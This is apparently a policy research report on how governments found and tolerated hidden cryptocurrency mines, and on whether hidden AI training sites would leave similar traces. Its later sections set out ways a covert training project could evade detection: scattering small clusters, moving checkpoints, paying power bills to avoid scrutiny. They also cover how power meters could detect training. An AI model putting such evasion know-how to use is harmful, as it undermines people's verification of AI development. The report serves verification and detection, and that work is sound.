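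In Venezuela, a miner needed a licence from Sunacrip, the cryptocurrency regulator, and approval from Corpoelec, the state power company. According to the cryptocurrency news site CriptoNoticias, Corpoelec had to set a tariff for each project and report on whether the grid could supply it. On paper, this was a much better system than Abkhazia's, because the power company reviewed each mine's load in advance. But a licence gave miners limited protection, and CriptoNoticias reported that officials had disconnected some licensed farms.

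In March 2023, investigators opened a case against officials who had allegedly sold crude oil through Sunacrip without paying the state oil company. They arrested roughly 80 people, including the head of Sunacrip, and regulators ordered all mining to stop. Mining groups estimated that 75,000 machines went offline, according to *With a Ban on Crypto Mining, Venezuela Is Killing an Industry* (Yapur and Itriago Acosta). At 3.3 kW each, those machines would have drawn about 250 MW.

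The miners had little to do with the alleged fraud. Most mined Bitcoin, and nobody could mine the petro because the government had issued all of it in advance. The intelligence police checked whether money from the oil scheme had paid for any of the machines, but by that summer Yapur and Itriago Acosta knew of no miner who had been detained or charged. They also found that few people understood why the ban was continuing.

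As in Kazakhstan, registered miners were the easiest to shut down. Sunacrip's collapse also removed the only way to become legal again. CriptoNoticias reported that by 2024 no public body could issue a mining licence, so anyone who restarted a mine was unlicensed, even if they had held a licence before and paid for all their electricity.

In May 2024, the Venezuelan government's stated reason for acting against miners changed from corruption to protecting the grid. On 16 May, police and soldiers seized 2,304 machines in an industrial zone in Maracay, the capital of Aragua state, as part of the oil corruption investigation, according to CriptoNoticias. Within a day, the electricity ministry announced a plan to disconnect every mining farm from the national grid to protect the supply, as heise's *Venezuela wants to disconnect all crypto mining farms from the power grid* reported. The order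 left the same gap as the Abkhaz law, since it did not appear to cover miners with their own off-grid power, according to TheEnergyMag's *Venezuela Cracks Down On Bitcoin Miners Amid Grid Concerns*.

Rafael Lacava, the governor of neighbouring Carabobo, blamed miners for the frequent blackouts and said that the country had already seized more than 11,000 machines, according to CriptoNoticias. That is about 15% of the 75,000 that stopped in 2023. An analyst at a group that monitors public services put available supply at about 10,000 MW and demand at about 13,000 MW. Even if all 75,000 machines had been running again, they would have accounted for only 8% of the shortfall of about 3,000 MW.

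### The 2026 ban and the Maracay raid

American forces seized Maduro on 3 January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president, according to EUAA (2026), the European Union's asylum agency. Her government's mining ban of May 2026 was not a new policy; the electricity ministry "reiterated" the ban when demand passed 15,500 MW, Zerpa (2026) reported for Bloomberg in *Venezuela's Faulty Power Grid Risks Derailing Economic Comeback*.

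*Venezuela Cracks Down on Illegal Bitcoin Mining Operations* (Miller, 2026) reports that on 18 May police and soldiers seized about 4,000 machines in a different industrial zone in Maracay, from a mine that had been drawing 8 to 10 MW. This short article on an investment website gives no source for its figures, so the details of the raid are less certain than the ban. The figures are at least plausible, since they imply 2 to 2.5 kW per machine. In August, Diosdado Cabello, the secretary general of the ruling party, repeated that mining was completely prohibited and said that residents had reported mines in Aragua, according to *PSUV despliega campaña de ahorro eléctrico y ratifica prohibición de minería cripto* (Hernandez, 2026), a report for the state-backed broadcaster teleSUR.

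A mine the size of the one in Maracay could not have caused the blackouts. Demand reached 15,726 MW that month, but only about 12,000 MW was available, according to Adnkronos' *Venezuela, blackout alert, public employees working on alternate days* (2026). The mine would have accounted for less than 0.3% of that shortfall.

Other causes of Venezuela's power shortages are easier to document. The country still cannot generate enough electricity, even though use per person has fallen by about 30% since 2014. Caracas Chronicles' *Delcy's Fragile Reopening Meets the Old Power Crisis* (2026) attributes the shortfall to decades of underinvestment and mismanagement. Earthquakes also damaged power plants in June 2026. Demand has since risen further, to 16,597 MW on 23 November. The official notice, PSUV's *Venezuela registró este lunes la mayor demanda de energía* (2026), attributes the increase to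 hot weather and economic recovery and does not mention miners.

A ban on mining still appeals to a government in this position because it costs almost nothing and a raid produces thousands of machines to show on television. Repairing the grid would take years and about $20 billion. Police also continue to enforce the ban on a much smaller scale. In early December, they confiscated seven machines from a man wanted in Argentina for robbery, according to Últimas Noticias' *Decomisadas 7 máquinas de minar criptomonedas a un hombre* (2026).

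### Do officials already know where the large mines are?

Many Abkhazians believe that officials know about the large mines. Khashig argued in JAMnews that police and energy officials must already have information about every major mine, and that denying this would suggest collusion. If he is right, most large-scale mining in Abkhazia is "grey" in the strict sense. He offered no list of mines or internal document, so his claim is an inference from how hard a large mine is to hide.

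The best-known case is a farm in Akarmara, a former coal-mining village. Social media posts claimed that it held 500 machines and belonged to an influential person close to then-president Aslan Bzhania. A week later, the interior ministry named two ordinary residents as the owners and apparently counted 108 machines. JAMnews attributes the figure of 500 to both the posts and the ministry at different points, but its other calculations use 108. Many people took the delay as a sign that someone had altered the ministry's report. A slow investigation could also explain it, and the claim that the owner was close to Bzhania has no named source.

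Either count implies a large load for a village. At 3.3 kW each, 108 machines draw about 360 kW and 500 draw 1,650 kW. The Telegram channel Aiashara estimated that the 108 machines used 21,000 kWh a day, or 875 kW, on the grounds that they were a more powerful industrial model. Anyone who read a meter at the local substation should have noticed any of these loads. The channel also reported, citing unofficial sources, that the head of the district administration had resigned over the discovery. A resignation would be consistent with either complicity or embarrassment at having missed the mine.

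The repair shop with 171 machines was close to Chernomorenergo's offices, but that is only weak evidence that the company knew about the mining. A farm of 49 machines in a barn is more suggestive because, according to Caucasian Knot, it had an industrial transformer illegally connected to the grid. Connecting one safely takes skill and knowledge of the local network, so a current or former power company employee may have helped, although no official has said so.

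In Venezuela, the main evidence that officials knew about the mining is the 2026 mine in Maracay. It was in the same city as the 2024 seizure, and Corpoelec had been under orders for two years to disconnect every mine. At 8 to 10 MW, it would also have been one of the larger customers in the area. If the miners took over a closed factory that already had a large enough connection, Corpoelec would not have needed to install anything. But its staff could still have seen the load on the feeder, so either they did not look or they saw it and did not act.

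A government may also know about a mine but be unable to close it. In September 2023, more than 11,000 police and soldiers stormed Tocorón prison, long the headquarters of the Tren de Aragua gang, and found dozens of mining machines and rocket launchers inside (AFP, *Bitcoin machines, rocket-launchers seized in Venezuela prison*, 2023). The authorities arrested four guards as suspected accomplices. Some state employees almost certainly knew about the machines, but the state did not control the prison.

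Khashig's claim is therefore plausible for the largest mines if it means that someone in the local power company or administration knew. There is much less evidence that ministers knew. The claim has become stronger since Abkhazia set up a joint energy security headquarters, which includes the interior ministry, state security, customs and Chernomorenergo and meets about every two weeks to compare data. Officials who sit on it have less excuse for missing a large mine. The claim is much less convincing for small miners like Beslan, whose machine used about as much power as his neighbours' heaters.

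### Why officials let it continue

The best-documented reason governments tolerate mining is that it provides household income. In Abkhazia, the pandemic cut tourism and farm exports to Russia, and residents turned to mining because electricity was nearly free. Shutting down the machines would have taken money from people who had few other ways to earn it. In Venezuela, mining helped families survive hyperinflation. This reason applies mostly to small mines and does little to explain why a government would tolerate a 10 MW site.

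Private profit is a better explanation for the large sites, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Benson wrote that Abkhazia's blackouts were cutting the earnings of influential local groups just as Bitcoin reached record prices. Khashig suspected officials of planning to hand hydroelectric plants to miners or a favoured tenant, though he admitted their intentions were unclear. In the Venezuelan corruption case, the money allegedly stolen came from oil sales, not mining.

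The need for hard currency explains why Maduro promoted cryptocurrency, but not why he allowed mining. Miners could exchange their bitcoin for dollars, but the coins belonged to them, not the treasury. The government could raise money from cryptocurrency without miners, and it reported raising $735 million from the launch of the petro, though nobody has independently confirmed that figure.

Fear of unrest probably matters too, especially in Abkhazia. The government could charge people what electricity costs instead of raiding homes, but JAMnews found almost universal opposition to higher tariffs. Kvarchia, the legislator later wounded in the shooting, said in 2023 that half the population did not pay for electricity and would not start. Protesters can force the government out within days, so it has good reason to avoid a conflict over electricity bills.

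The same fear can turn a government against miners. When outages last for hours, the people who lose power outnumber those who mine. In late 2024, angry women confronted Abkhazia's energy minister. *Venezuelans Rage as Blackouts Intensify* (Caracas Chronicles, 2026) reports that residents of several Venezuelan states protested over blackouts in July and August 2026, including in two towns in Aragua. Governments can therefore tolerate mining most easily while the grid can carry the extra load. A hidden computing site that caused no outages would not create this pressure.

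### What ended the tolerance

In Abkhazia, blackouts and a bill from Russia turned the government against mining. Russia had long paid for the winter imports through its financial aid, so the Abkhaz government lost little when miners used more. In late 2023, Russia began to charge 3.90 roubles per kWh, and mining visibly cost the Abkhaz budget money for the first time. Russia asked for 900 million roubles (about $9.7 million) for November and December, which implies about 231 million kWh of imports at that price. A steady 40 MW of mining would have used 58 million kWh over those two months, or a quarter of the total.

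Russia did not keep up its pressure on Abkhazia, and mining was not their main dispute. Benson links the suspension of Russian funding in late 2024 to the protests against the deal for Russian investors. On 23 December 2024, five days after the killing, Russia resumed free electricity deliveries. It provided 327 million kWh at first, then more until April 2025, and in January 2026 it agreed to extend that winter's deliveries. The aid helped people who would otherwise have had no heating, but it also reduced the pressure on Abkhazia to change its tariffs or act against miners.

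Venezuela legalised mining after the worst blackout in its history and halted it in March 2023 because of a corruption case, so blackouts can't explain either decision. The purge removed the officials who had promoted the industry and closed the regulator that licensed it, which left miners without political protection or legal status. A year later, the electricity shortage became the main justification for the ban, and it has kept the ban in place under a different president.

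Each of these causes left room for mining to return. Venezuela's purge shut down the licensed miners, but three years later someone was running thousands of machines in Maracay. Abkhazia's current ban expires on 31 December 2026, in midwinter, when officials have the most reason to renew it. They will have much less reason to enforce it by summer, when power is reliable and a mining machine again looks like a safe purchase.

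## Where do miners go after a crackdown?

Some miners move abroad after a crackdown, some move within the country, and others stay put and hide. China's 2021 ban led to all three. Most Chinese machines stopped within weeks, but in June 2026 the country still had about 12% of the world's hashrate, third after the United States and Russia (Philpot, 2026, *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*). Early maps made the move abroad look larger and faster than it was, because many miners who seemed to have left had only hidden their location.

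### China bans mining

Chinese miners were used to moving. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that in the 2020 rainy season, when hydropower was cheap, Sichuan's share of the country's mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1%, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%. China's share of world mining was already falling, from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021.

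Inner Mongolia closed its mines by April 2021 to meet energy targets, according to China Daily's *Inner Mongolia shutters cryptocurrency mining operations* (2021). The national ban followed in May. China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021) reported that in June, officials in Sichuan listed 26 suspected mines and said they would close any they confirmed. World hashrate fell by 38% that month, according to Rauchs's *Geographic shift* (2021). This fall means that a very large number of machines stopped. Miners couldn't have caused it by hiding their location, because analysts don't use location data to estimate the world total.

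On 24 September, the central government prohibited new mines and told officials to look for the remaining ones. According to Huang's *China cracking down on cryptocurrency 'mining'*, officials were to screen for abnormal electricity use, inspect large users, and list every working mine with its owner, hashrate and electricity consumption. The People's Bank of China's *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading* also ordered improvements to the technology for tracking mining online.

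### Tracing miners through their pools

The communications regulator in the coastal province of Jiangsu soon reported that it had found 4,502 internet addresses involved in mining. Mining at these addresses used 260,000 kWh a day in total, according to Forkast. That is an average load of 10.8 MW, or 2.4 kW per address, which is less than one mining machine draws. Each address sent only 30 kilobits a second to mining pools, too little for investigators to pick out by volume, but they could see that the data was going to a pool. The next step was to match the address to an electricity account, according to Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021).

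The search found very little Bitcoin mining. The regulator put the total hashrate at just over 10 petahashes per second, or 0.01 exahashes per second (EH/s). Machines of average efficiency would need about 0.3 MW for that, and machines a quarter as efficient would need about a tenth of the estimated 10.8 MW. Most of these people were probably mining other currencies on graphics processors, unless the electricity estimate was much too high. China's total that autumn was about 30 EH/s according to pool data, 3,000 times what Jiangsu had found. Jiangsu was never a centre of Bitcoin mining, so this is a poor test of what the method could do in Sichuan or Xinjiang.

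About a fifth of Jiangsu's addresses belonged to public institutions. Neighbouring Zhejiang searched specifically for such addresses. It screened 4,699 addresses, traced 184 of them to 77 public bodies and sent inspectors to 20, according to CoinDesk's *China’s Zhejiang Busts GPU Mining Operation in Public Facilities* (2021). Some of the other addresses may have had no machines behind them. Researchers at Cambridge had earlier found that one pool's data overstated mining in Zhejiang because miners elsewhere were connecting through intermediaries there.

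BNN Bloomberg reported that some miners claimed to be data researchers or storage facilities. In 2022, Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission told data-centre companies to check their own sites, including their customers' machines, and to sign a pledge by 25 June that they took no part in mining. A company that broke its pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on its public credit record. Self-inspection costs a government very little, but it works only if the companies check their sites honestly or fear an inspection.

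### Why China vanished from the map

The best-known map of Bitcoin mining comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Each participating pool works out which countries its customers' internet addresses are in and sends the Centre only the total hashrate for each country. The Centre then assumes that the rest of the world's mining is split among countries in the same proportions. According to the Centre's *Methodology*, the sample covered between 32% and 38% of world hashrate, and pools formerly headquartered in China dominated it.

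The map is wrong wherever miners connect through an intermediary in another country. In August 2021 it showed 9% of the world's hashrate in Ireland and Germany combined, though the Centre knew of no significant mining in either. Miners normally lose money by using a distant intermediary, because a result that arrives late may earn nothing. The Centre therefore considers the error moderate except after a shock such as a ban.

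On this map, China's share fell from 34.3% in June 2021 to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22.3% in September. Nobody could have built that many hidden mines in a month. CoinDesk's *China Can't Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022) argued that frightened miners had disguised their location, then stopped doing so once the crackdown seemed less serious. The Centre gave a similar explanation in *Bitcoin mining – an (un)surprising resurgence?* (2022), adding that miners had probably come to trust intermediaries inside China.

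The published figures allow a rough check. Dividing one country's monthly hashrate by its share of the world total gives the world total for that month. Subtracting China's hashrate then gives the combined hashrate of all other countries.

| Month | World (EH/s) | Reported in China | Reported elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 120 | 41 | 79 |
| August 2021 | 121 | 0 | 121 |
| September 2021 | 137 | 30 | 106 |
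| January 2022 | 188 | 40 | 148 |

Hashrate outside China appears to grow by 42 EH/s in two months and then shrink by about 15 EH/s in one. Actual mining is unlikely to have changed that way. If mining outside China did not shrink in September, about half of the 30 EH/s that "returned" to China was already running in August but was attributed to other countries. The mix of pools in the sample may explain part of the jump, since the sample's coverage rose from 34% to 38% at about that time.

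The fall in the world total shows that miners did shut down machines in June, rather than only moving them. Some of those machines later restarted in China, where their owners hid them, so the figure of zero for China was false.

### To Kazakhstan, and then where?

Kazakhstan's share of world mining rose from 8.2% in April 2021 to 18.1% in August, but most of that rise would have happened even if no Chinese machines had moved there. If China's 46% had disappeared and nobody else had added a machine, Kazakhstan's share would have risen to 15.2%. The same calculation raises the United States' share from 16.8% to 31.1%, compared with a reported 35.4%.

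Later figures are better evidence that machines moved. Kazakhstan's hashrate grew from about 22 EH/s in August to 27.3 EH/s in October, after Chinese miners had begun to reappear in China's own total. At 100 trillion guesses a second, typical of new machines that year, the increase equals 55,000 machines. Kazakhstan got older machines, so it would have taken more of them. Mark Zhou, who runs a large Chinese repair company, said in Forkast's *Beijing banned crypto mining, so China miners went underground* that miners going to Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan preferred second-hand machines, while those going to North America wanted new ones. His engineers handled about 20,000 machines a month, most of them bound for other countries.

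Much of the American growth came from new machines rather than machines moved from China. During the crackdown, one operator told The Information that it would add 100,000 machines in North America within a year. Those machines would provide 10 EH/s, nearly a fifth of the hashrate the United States gained in the year to January 2022.

Kazakhstan's hashrate began to fall once the country restricted miners' power. It was 24.8 EH/s in January 2022 and 15 EH/s in June 2026, when Kazakhstan dropped out of the top ten. The two figures come from different firms using different methods, but electricity use has probably fallen even more than the hashrate because newer machines make far more guesses per kilowatt-hour.

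It is much less clear where the machines went. Country totals don't show the movement of individual machines, which owners can sell, ship or scrap. In the year to June 2026, Kazakhstan's hashrate fell by 6 EH/s while neighbouring Kyrgyzstan's rose from 1.5 to 4 EH/s. Some miners may have crossed the border. But Bitcoin's price had halved since October 2025 and owners everywhere were switching off old machines, so many of Kazakhstan's second-hand machines may have stayed there, unused.

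### The miners who stayed in China

A Chinese miner whom Forkast calls Lee sent his company's machines to the United States and Canada but kept more than 20 of his own. In less than a month, he moved them from large mining farms to five rural sites. South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* cites an estimate that each idle machine lost about 170 yuan ($27) of profit a day, so a month's delay would have cost Lee about $16,000 for 20 machines. A miner who went abroad also had to pay for shipping and find a site with spare power while his machines earned nothing.

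Lee thought miners with good connections to local officials could stay. Some officials did help miners. The Communist Party expelled Xiao Yi, a former senior official in Jiangxi province, over accusations that included supporting mining.

Hidden mining has grown a lot since then. In October 2025, TheMinerMag's *Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) put China at 14% of world hashrate, or about 145 EH/s. The data firm CryptoQuant estimated 15–20%, according to Channels Television's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025). Sales figures, which don't depend on internet addresses, support these estimates. The mining machine maker Canaan earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024.

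By June 2026 the estimate had slipped to 115 EH/s, a smaller share of the world's hashrate than in September 2021 but nearly four times the amount. At the average efficiency in the Cambridge survey, producing that much would take about a million machines and 3,200 MW, more than any official estimate of hidden mining in Iran.

A country as closely policed as China probably noticed 3,200 MW of mining. Miners and machine makers told Reuters that mining was especially active in places with surplus power, such as Xinjiang, and that some local governments had built more data centres than they could fill. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) concluded that officials had tolerated mines in remote parts of Xinjiang as long as the operators kept quiet. If so, much of China's mining is "grey", and its survival is weak evidence of whether the search methods of 2021 work.

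Inspections in Xinjiang in December 2025 showed how hard it is to measure a crackdown from outside. *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (Harper, 2025) reported that as much as 100 EH/s was going offline, and an industry figure counted at least 400,000 machines. These numbers are consistent only if hidden Chinese mines run some of the newest machines in the world, because producing 100 EH/s from 1.3 GW requires more than twice the industry's average efficiency in mid-2024. At that average, 400,000 machines would produce 47 EH/s.

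A cold snap in the United States made the closures even harder to measure. Two pools with mostly North American customers lost about 200 EH/s as miners there cut their power use. Pools of Chinese origin lost about 100 EH/s, but nearly all of them recovered within days, and only SpiderPool stayed down, by about 20 EH/s. TheEnergyMag considered 20 EH/s the more likely size of the lasting closures. That is a good estimate of what stayed off, but it excludes miners who shut down for the inspectors' visit and restarted afterwards.

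A country's hashrate can rise under a ban without miners evading it. Venezuela's rose from about 5 to 6 EH/s in the spring of 2026, while the government was reaffirming its ban. A specialist quoted by Philpot thinks the state runs most of the country's mining, using power that the grid can't deliver to anyone else.

### Rented houses and a truck

Small operators can stay in the country by renting a house or warehouse, running machines there for a few months and then renting another. In Ukraine, the security service, the SBU, found more than 350 machines in rented warehouses where operators had been stealing power for about three months. Coinlive's *Malaysia Loses Over RM4.57 Billion (US$1.1 Billion) To Illegal Crypto Mining Operations* says that Malaysian miners often change locations to avoid raids, but gives no figures. Nobody has published how long a typical mine stays in one place.

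Malaysia's Tenaga Nasional has tried to deal with miners who move by recording people as well as buildings in its database of suspect premises, according to The Star's *Tenaga Nasional incurs losses of RM4.6bil from crypto power theft* (2025). A record of buildings alone would not help find a miner who never returns to the same building. With names, the company can notice when a suspected tenant opens an account elsewhere, or when one landlord's houses are repeatedly used for mining.

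The names don't help, though, when a miner has used a stolen identity or left the account in his landlord's name. In May 2026 the deputy energy minister, Abdul Rahman, advised owners to transfer accounts to their tenants so that whoever uses the power is responsible for it, Malay Mail reported. This protects landlords and should also make the database more useful. Tenaga Nasional's new substation meters are a backstop, since a thief who moves adds to the losses at his new substation whatever name he gives.

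In June 2025, inspectors checking power lines in Buryatia, in eastern Siberia, found a cryptocurrency mine in a KamAZ truck. It held 95 machines connected to a 10-kilovolt line, according to Atlas21's *Illegal mining* (2025). At 3.3 kW each, they would have drawn about 310 kW. ForkLog's *Mining farm found in an old truck in the Novosibirsk region* describes a second truck, parked at a timber works, that could move between substations. Mines like these can move, but they still need a power connection, and in both cases inspectors found the illegal connection.

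### When does a ban only move mining?

Bitcoin issues the same number of new coins however many people mine, so each machine earns more when others stop. When 38% of world hashrate disappeared in June 2021, each remaining machine would mine on average 1.6 times as many coins (1 ÷ 0.62) once Bitcoin had adjusted its difficulty. Sites that had been too expensive became profitable, and Chinese owners were selling machines that could fill them. By 21 December, world hashrate had almost returned to its level before the ban.

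This argument explains a lot, but other sites don't automatically replace the mining that a ban shuts down. The sites that take over generally have more expensive power, or miners would have used them already, so a ban should leave world mining somewhat smaller than it would have been. In 2021 a rise in Bitcoin's price hid any such effect, but in 2026 the price fell by half, world hashrate dropped about 12% from its peak, and few people wanted to buy a closed mine's machines.

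Miners also can't relocate if their machines would be unprofitable elsewhere. An old machine that makes money only on stolen or nearly free power is scrap without that power, unless its owner finds another place to steal it. And if many countries with cheap electricity enforced bans together, the remaining sites would run short of power and buildings. Whether miners quit or move abroad may not matter to a country with blackouts, since its grid is relieved either way, but an international limit on AI training would gain nothing if the training moved to another country.

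AI developers do not divide a fixed reward among themselves, as miners do. If one country stopped training, developers elsewhere might win customers or a lead over their rivals, but their chips would not become 1.6 times as productive. Projects would still have reasons to move to a country with weaker rules.

### Could an AI cluster move as easily?

The studies of mining don't compare mining machines with AI servers, so this report bases its comparison on manufacturers' specifications and figures given earlier. A mining machine weighs about 15 kg, and Nvidia's standard server with eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kg. The table compares equipment that draws about the same power.

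| | Eight mining machines | 16 H100s in two servers |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 26 kW | 26 kW, with cooling |
| Weight | about 120 kg | about 260 kg |
| Price | about $12,000–23,000 | about $500,000 |
| Can each unit work alone? | Yes | Not on a shared training run |

Weight therefore wouldn't prevent someone from moving a small cluster, which would fit in a van. The truck in Buryatia had enough power for about 190 H100s, which could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in two months if they ran without a break. Nvidia's newer racks are harder to move. One with 72 chips weighs well over a tonne and needs liquid cooling, so the new site must have pipes and pumps ready as well as a large power supply.

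A mining machine needs power, airflow and a little internet traffic. If two of Lee's machines break during a move, the others can earn as much as before. The chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, so somebody has to reconnect and test the fast network between them before the run can continue. This might take a competent engineer a day or two for 16 chips in two servers, but it is likely to take weeks for thousands of chips, even if the building is ready.

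The delay matters more for larger clusters. A thousand H100s need 12 days to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so a two-week move more than doubles the time. Sixteen H100s need two years, so the same move adds only 2%. The smallest clusters can therefore move often without losing much time, and they are also the hardest to find.

A training run can also move without its chips. Unlike miners, who have nothing comparable to save, AI developers regularly save the model's current state, which fits on a few disks, and can continue training from it on another cluster. If inspectors seize the hardware but miss a copy of that state, the project keeps most of its progress.

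But the project needs more chips to use that copy. Replacing mining machines was easy in China because the government banned mining but let companies keep making and selling the machines, as Canaan pointed out to Reuters. AI chips are scarcer and cost far more, and the drafts of an international agreement would require tracking their sale. If Lee had lost one of his five sites, he could have bought new machines the next week. A hidden AI project that lost 16 H100s would need another half a million dollars and a seller willing to break the rules.

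## Would a hidden AI training site leave the same traces as a mine?

A small AI training site would look much like a mine that draws the same power, both on an electricity bill and in a thermal image. But most known mines were found because their owners stole electricity, misused a cheap tariff or overloaded local wiring, and an AI operator has little reason to do any of these. The AI site's other traces would be its expensive chips, its skilled staff and a regular pulse in its power use that a fast enough meter could detect.

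### Load, heat, traffic and people

Parshall estimates that an H100 draws 1.6 kW at the meter, including its share of the power for the server and cooling. The average mine that officials found in Tehran province had 14 machines and drew about 46 kW, roughly the same as 29 H100s. A utility that lists its heaviest users would therefore list a site with 29 H100s as well as the mine.

The load factor, or the share of its capacity that a site uses, is also similar, though a training site's may be higher. *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), from the US government's energy statistics agency, the EIA, uses a rough figure of 80% for large American mines. Many mines switch off when power is expensive, but the operator of a training site would avoid this because a training run loses time whenever it stops. Breakdowns would also be rare. Meta recorded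 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 chips, from which Parshall calculates that a 16-chip cluster would be interrupted about once every 132 days.

A kilowatt of electricity produces the same heat whatever the machines compute, but AI chips usually need more cooling equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026), Cambridge's index adds 1% to 20% to a mine's power use for cooling and other overheads. Parshall adds 60% for cooling H100s. He thinks 16 of them in a house would probably need a second air conditioner, running all year. An air conditioner running through the winter is a good clue in a suburb, but not behind a supermarket. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for hidden AI data centres with infrared images from aircraft or satellites, especially in combination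 with inspections of suspect sites, much as Malaysian inspectors use heat sensors.

Noise is harder to compare. A draft New York State report cited by the Congressional Research Service describes noise from mines as probably unavoidable. AI servers have fans too, but none of these studies measured how far away a small cluster can be heard.

Network traffic differs more. Investigators can find mining machines by their contact with known pools. Chips in a training run exchange far more data, so developers prefer to put them all in one building, and the traffic need not leave it. Separate islands of chips must exchange updates over the internet, but only occasionally, and they have no public pool whose address investigators could look up. Cutting off the internet, which revealed mining in two Dagestan villages, would probably fail too, because a run at a single site could continue without a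 connection and an island could keep working at least until its next exchange.

One person can run a small mine. Parshall estimates that a 16-chip island needs a technician's visit only about once a year, so few people would see it through maintenance alone. But electricians, internet providers and building staff may notice the installation, and somebody has to know how to train a model. Two of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include monitoring where AI researchers work. Searches for miners have no similar measure, because running a mining machine takes little expertise.

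The most promising difference is in hardware purchases. Three manufacturers make more than 85% of Bitcoin mining machines, according to the Congressional Research Service, so governments could have tried to track the machines. The draft agreements would require AI chips to be tracked. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that data centres need many other specialised components, so suppliers' records could help to reveal a hidden data centre. Those records would be more useful for finding thousands of chips than for finding 16, because ordinary air conditioning can cool 16 chips.

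### Why an AI operator can pay its bill

Electricity is most of a miner's cost but a small part of an AI operator's. The table compares one mining machine with one AI chip, assuming a round electricity price of $0.10 per kWh. The chip's price is close to the one implied by Scher and colleagues, who give $500,000 for 16 H100-equivalents, or about $31,000 each. The cost shares count only hardware and electricity.

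| | Mining machine | AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| Load | 3.3 kW | 1.6 kW, with cooling |
| Time in use | 3 years | 4 years |
| Electricity used | 86,700 kWh | 56,100 kWh |
| Electricity cost at $0.10 per kWh | $8,700 | $5,600 |
| Electricity's share of the total cost | 74% | 16% |
| The same share at $0.05 per kWh | 59% | 9% |

The Cambridge index assumes that miners pay the lower price. At either price, electricity is a much larger share of the miner's costs.

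Free power can also determine whether a miner earns anything. The Congressional Research Service describes a mining machine that makes 126 trillion guesses a second and draws 3,276 watts. In early March 2026, one bitcoin cost about $71,000, and miners were earning about 450 new coins a day. The world's hashrate that month ranged from 840 to 1,600 exahashes per second (EH/s). At 1,000 EH/s, the machine would have earned about $4.00 a day and used 79 kWh, which is 5.1 cents per kWh before transaction fees. Its owner would have lost nearly $4 a day if he paid $0.10 per kWh, roughly broken even at $0.05 without recovering the price of the machine, and kept the whole $4 if he stole the power.

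An AI operator has much more to lose than a miner by stealing electricity. Sixteen H100s use about $22,800 of electricity a year at $0.10 per kWh, but an operator caught stealing it would lose $500,000 of chips. Theft therefore stops paying once it adds about 5 percentage points to his yearly chance of being caught (22,800 ÷ 500,000). A miner saves about $2,900 a year on a $3,000 machine, so theft would still pay if it added 90 points. These estimates leave out fines and the falling value of used equipment. At Iran's seizure rate of about a tenth a year, theft would pay for the miner but not for the AI operator.

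An AI operator might still steal power to keep a large, steady load off its meter, rather than to save money. But the stolen power would appear as a loss in the utility's energy balance. Paying the bill avoids this and gives the utility no financial reason to investigate.

### One large site or thousands of small ones?

Parshall estimates that a site with 20,000 H100s would draw about 32 MW. If it ran continuously for two years, it could complete a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a thousand times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Iranian officials estimated in 2025 that hidden mines were using 1,400 to 2,000 MW, or 44 to 62 times as much power as that site would. Independent hashrate data implies only 250 MW, which is still eight times as much.

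Iran's unlicensed mines use a lot of power in total because there are so many of them, and the ones that officials find are mostly small. Their total therefore doesn't show that Iran could hide dozens of 32 MW training sites. About 700 mines of the average Tehran size would together draw 32 MW. Each would use less than 1% of what a typical American feeder carries at its peak, and could blend in with workshops and small factories. A 32 MW site would need as much power as five feeders, so the power company would have to provide a special connection. Parshall estimates that it would also need at least 4,000 square metres for the computers and another 1,000 for cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for finding data centres above about 10 MW.

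Kazakhstan is a better precedent for large sites. After the president ordered a search, inspectors quickly reached unregistered mines that averaged 6 to 16 MW. A 32 MW training site would be at least twice that size. Such a site could probably stay secret from outsiders for a while, but its own power company would be very unlikely to miss it.

Iran's figures give more reason to worry about chips hidden in small groups. If the million or so AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unexplained each drew as much power as an H100, they would use 1,600 MW, which is within the range of the Iranian estimates. Owners who scattered their chips as widely as Iran's miners scattered their machines could probably hide most of them for years from a search no better than Iran's. The Iranian figures don't show whether chips scattered that widely could train a powerful model together.

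### Can a meter recognise training?

An inspector may already know about a computing site and want to check what it is doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers the case where the operator says that a site runs only inference, which means using finished models to answer requests. The paper examines whether a power meter outside the operator's control could reveal that the site is training a model instead.

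Training draws power in a steady rhythm. In each step, all the chips compute at high power, then draw about 30% less while they exchange results. In the model that Kimpson and colleagues used, this cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. Inference normally has no steady rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

The rhythm drifts, since every step waits for the slowest chip and chips slow down when they overheat. A test that looks for one fixed frequency can lose track of it. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave researchers use to follow a wandering tone. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. In each frame, it measures the power in 23 narrow frequency bands and calculates each band's contrast, the logarithm of its power divided by that of the median band. It then finds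 the path from frame to frame, one band per frame, that has the highest score:

score = (total contrast along the path − total number of bands jumped) ÷ number of frames

A training run scores high because its rhythm stands out in every frame and shifts little between frames. Random noise also has peaks, but they are scattered, and the penalty for jumping between them keeps the score low. The method classifies a signal as training if it scores higher than 99% of simulated inference signals.

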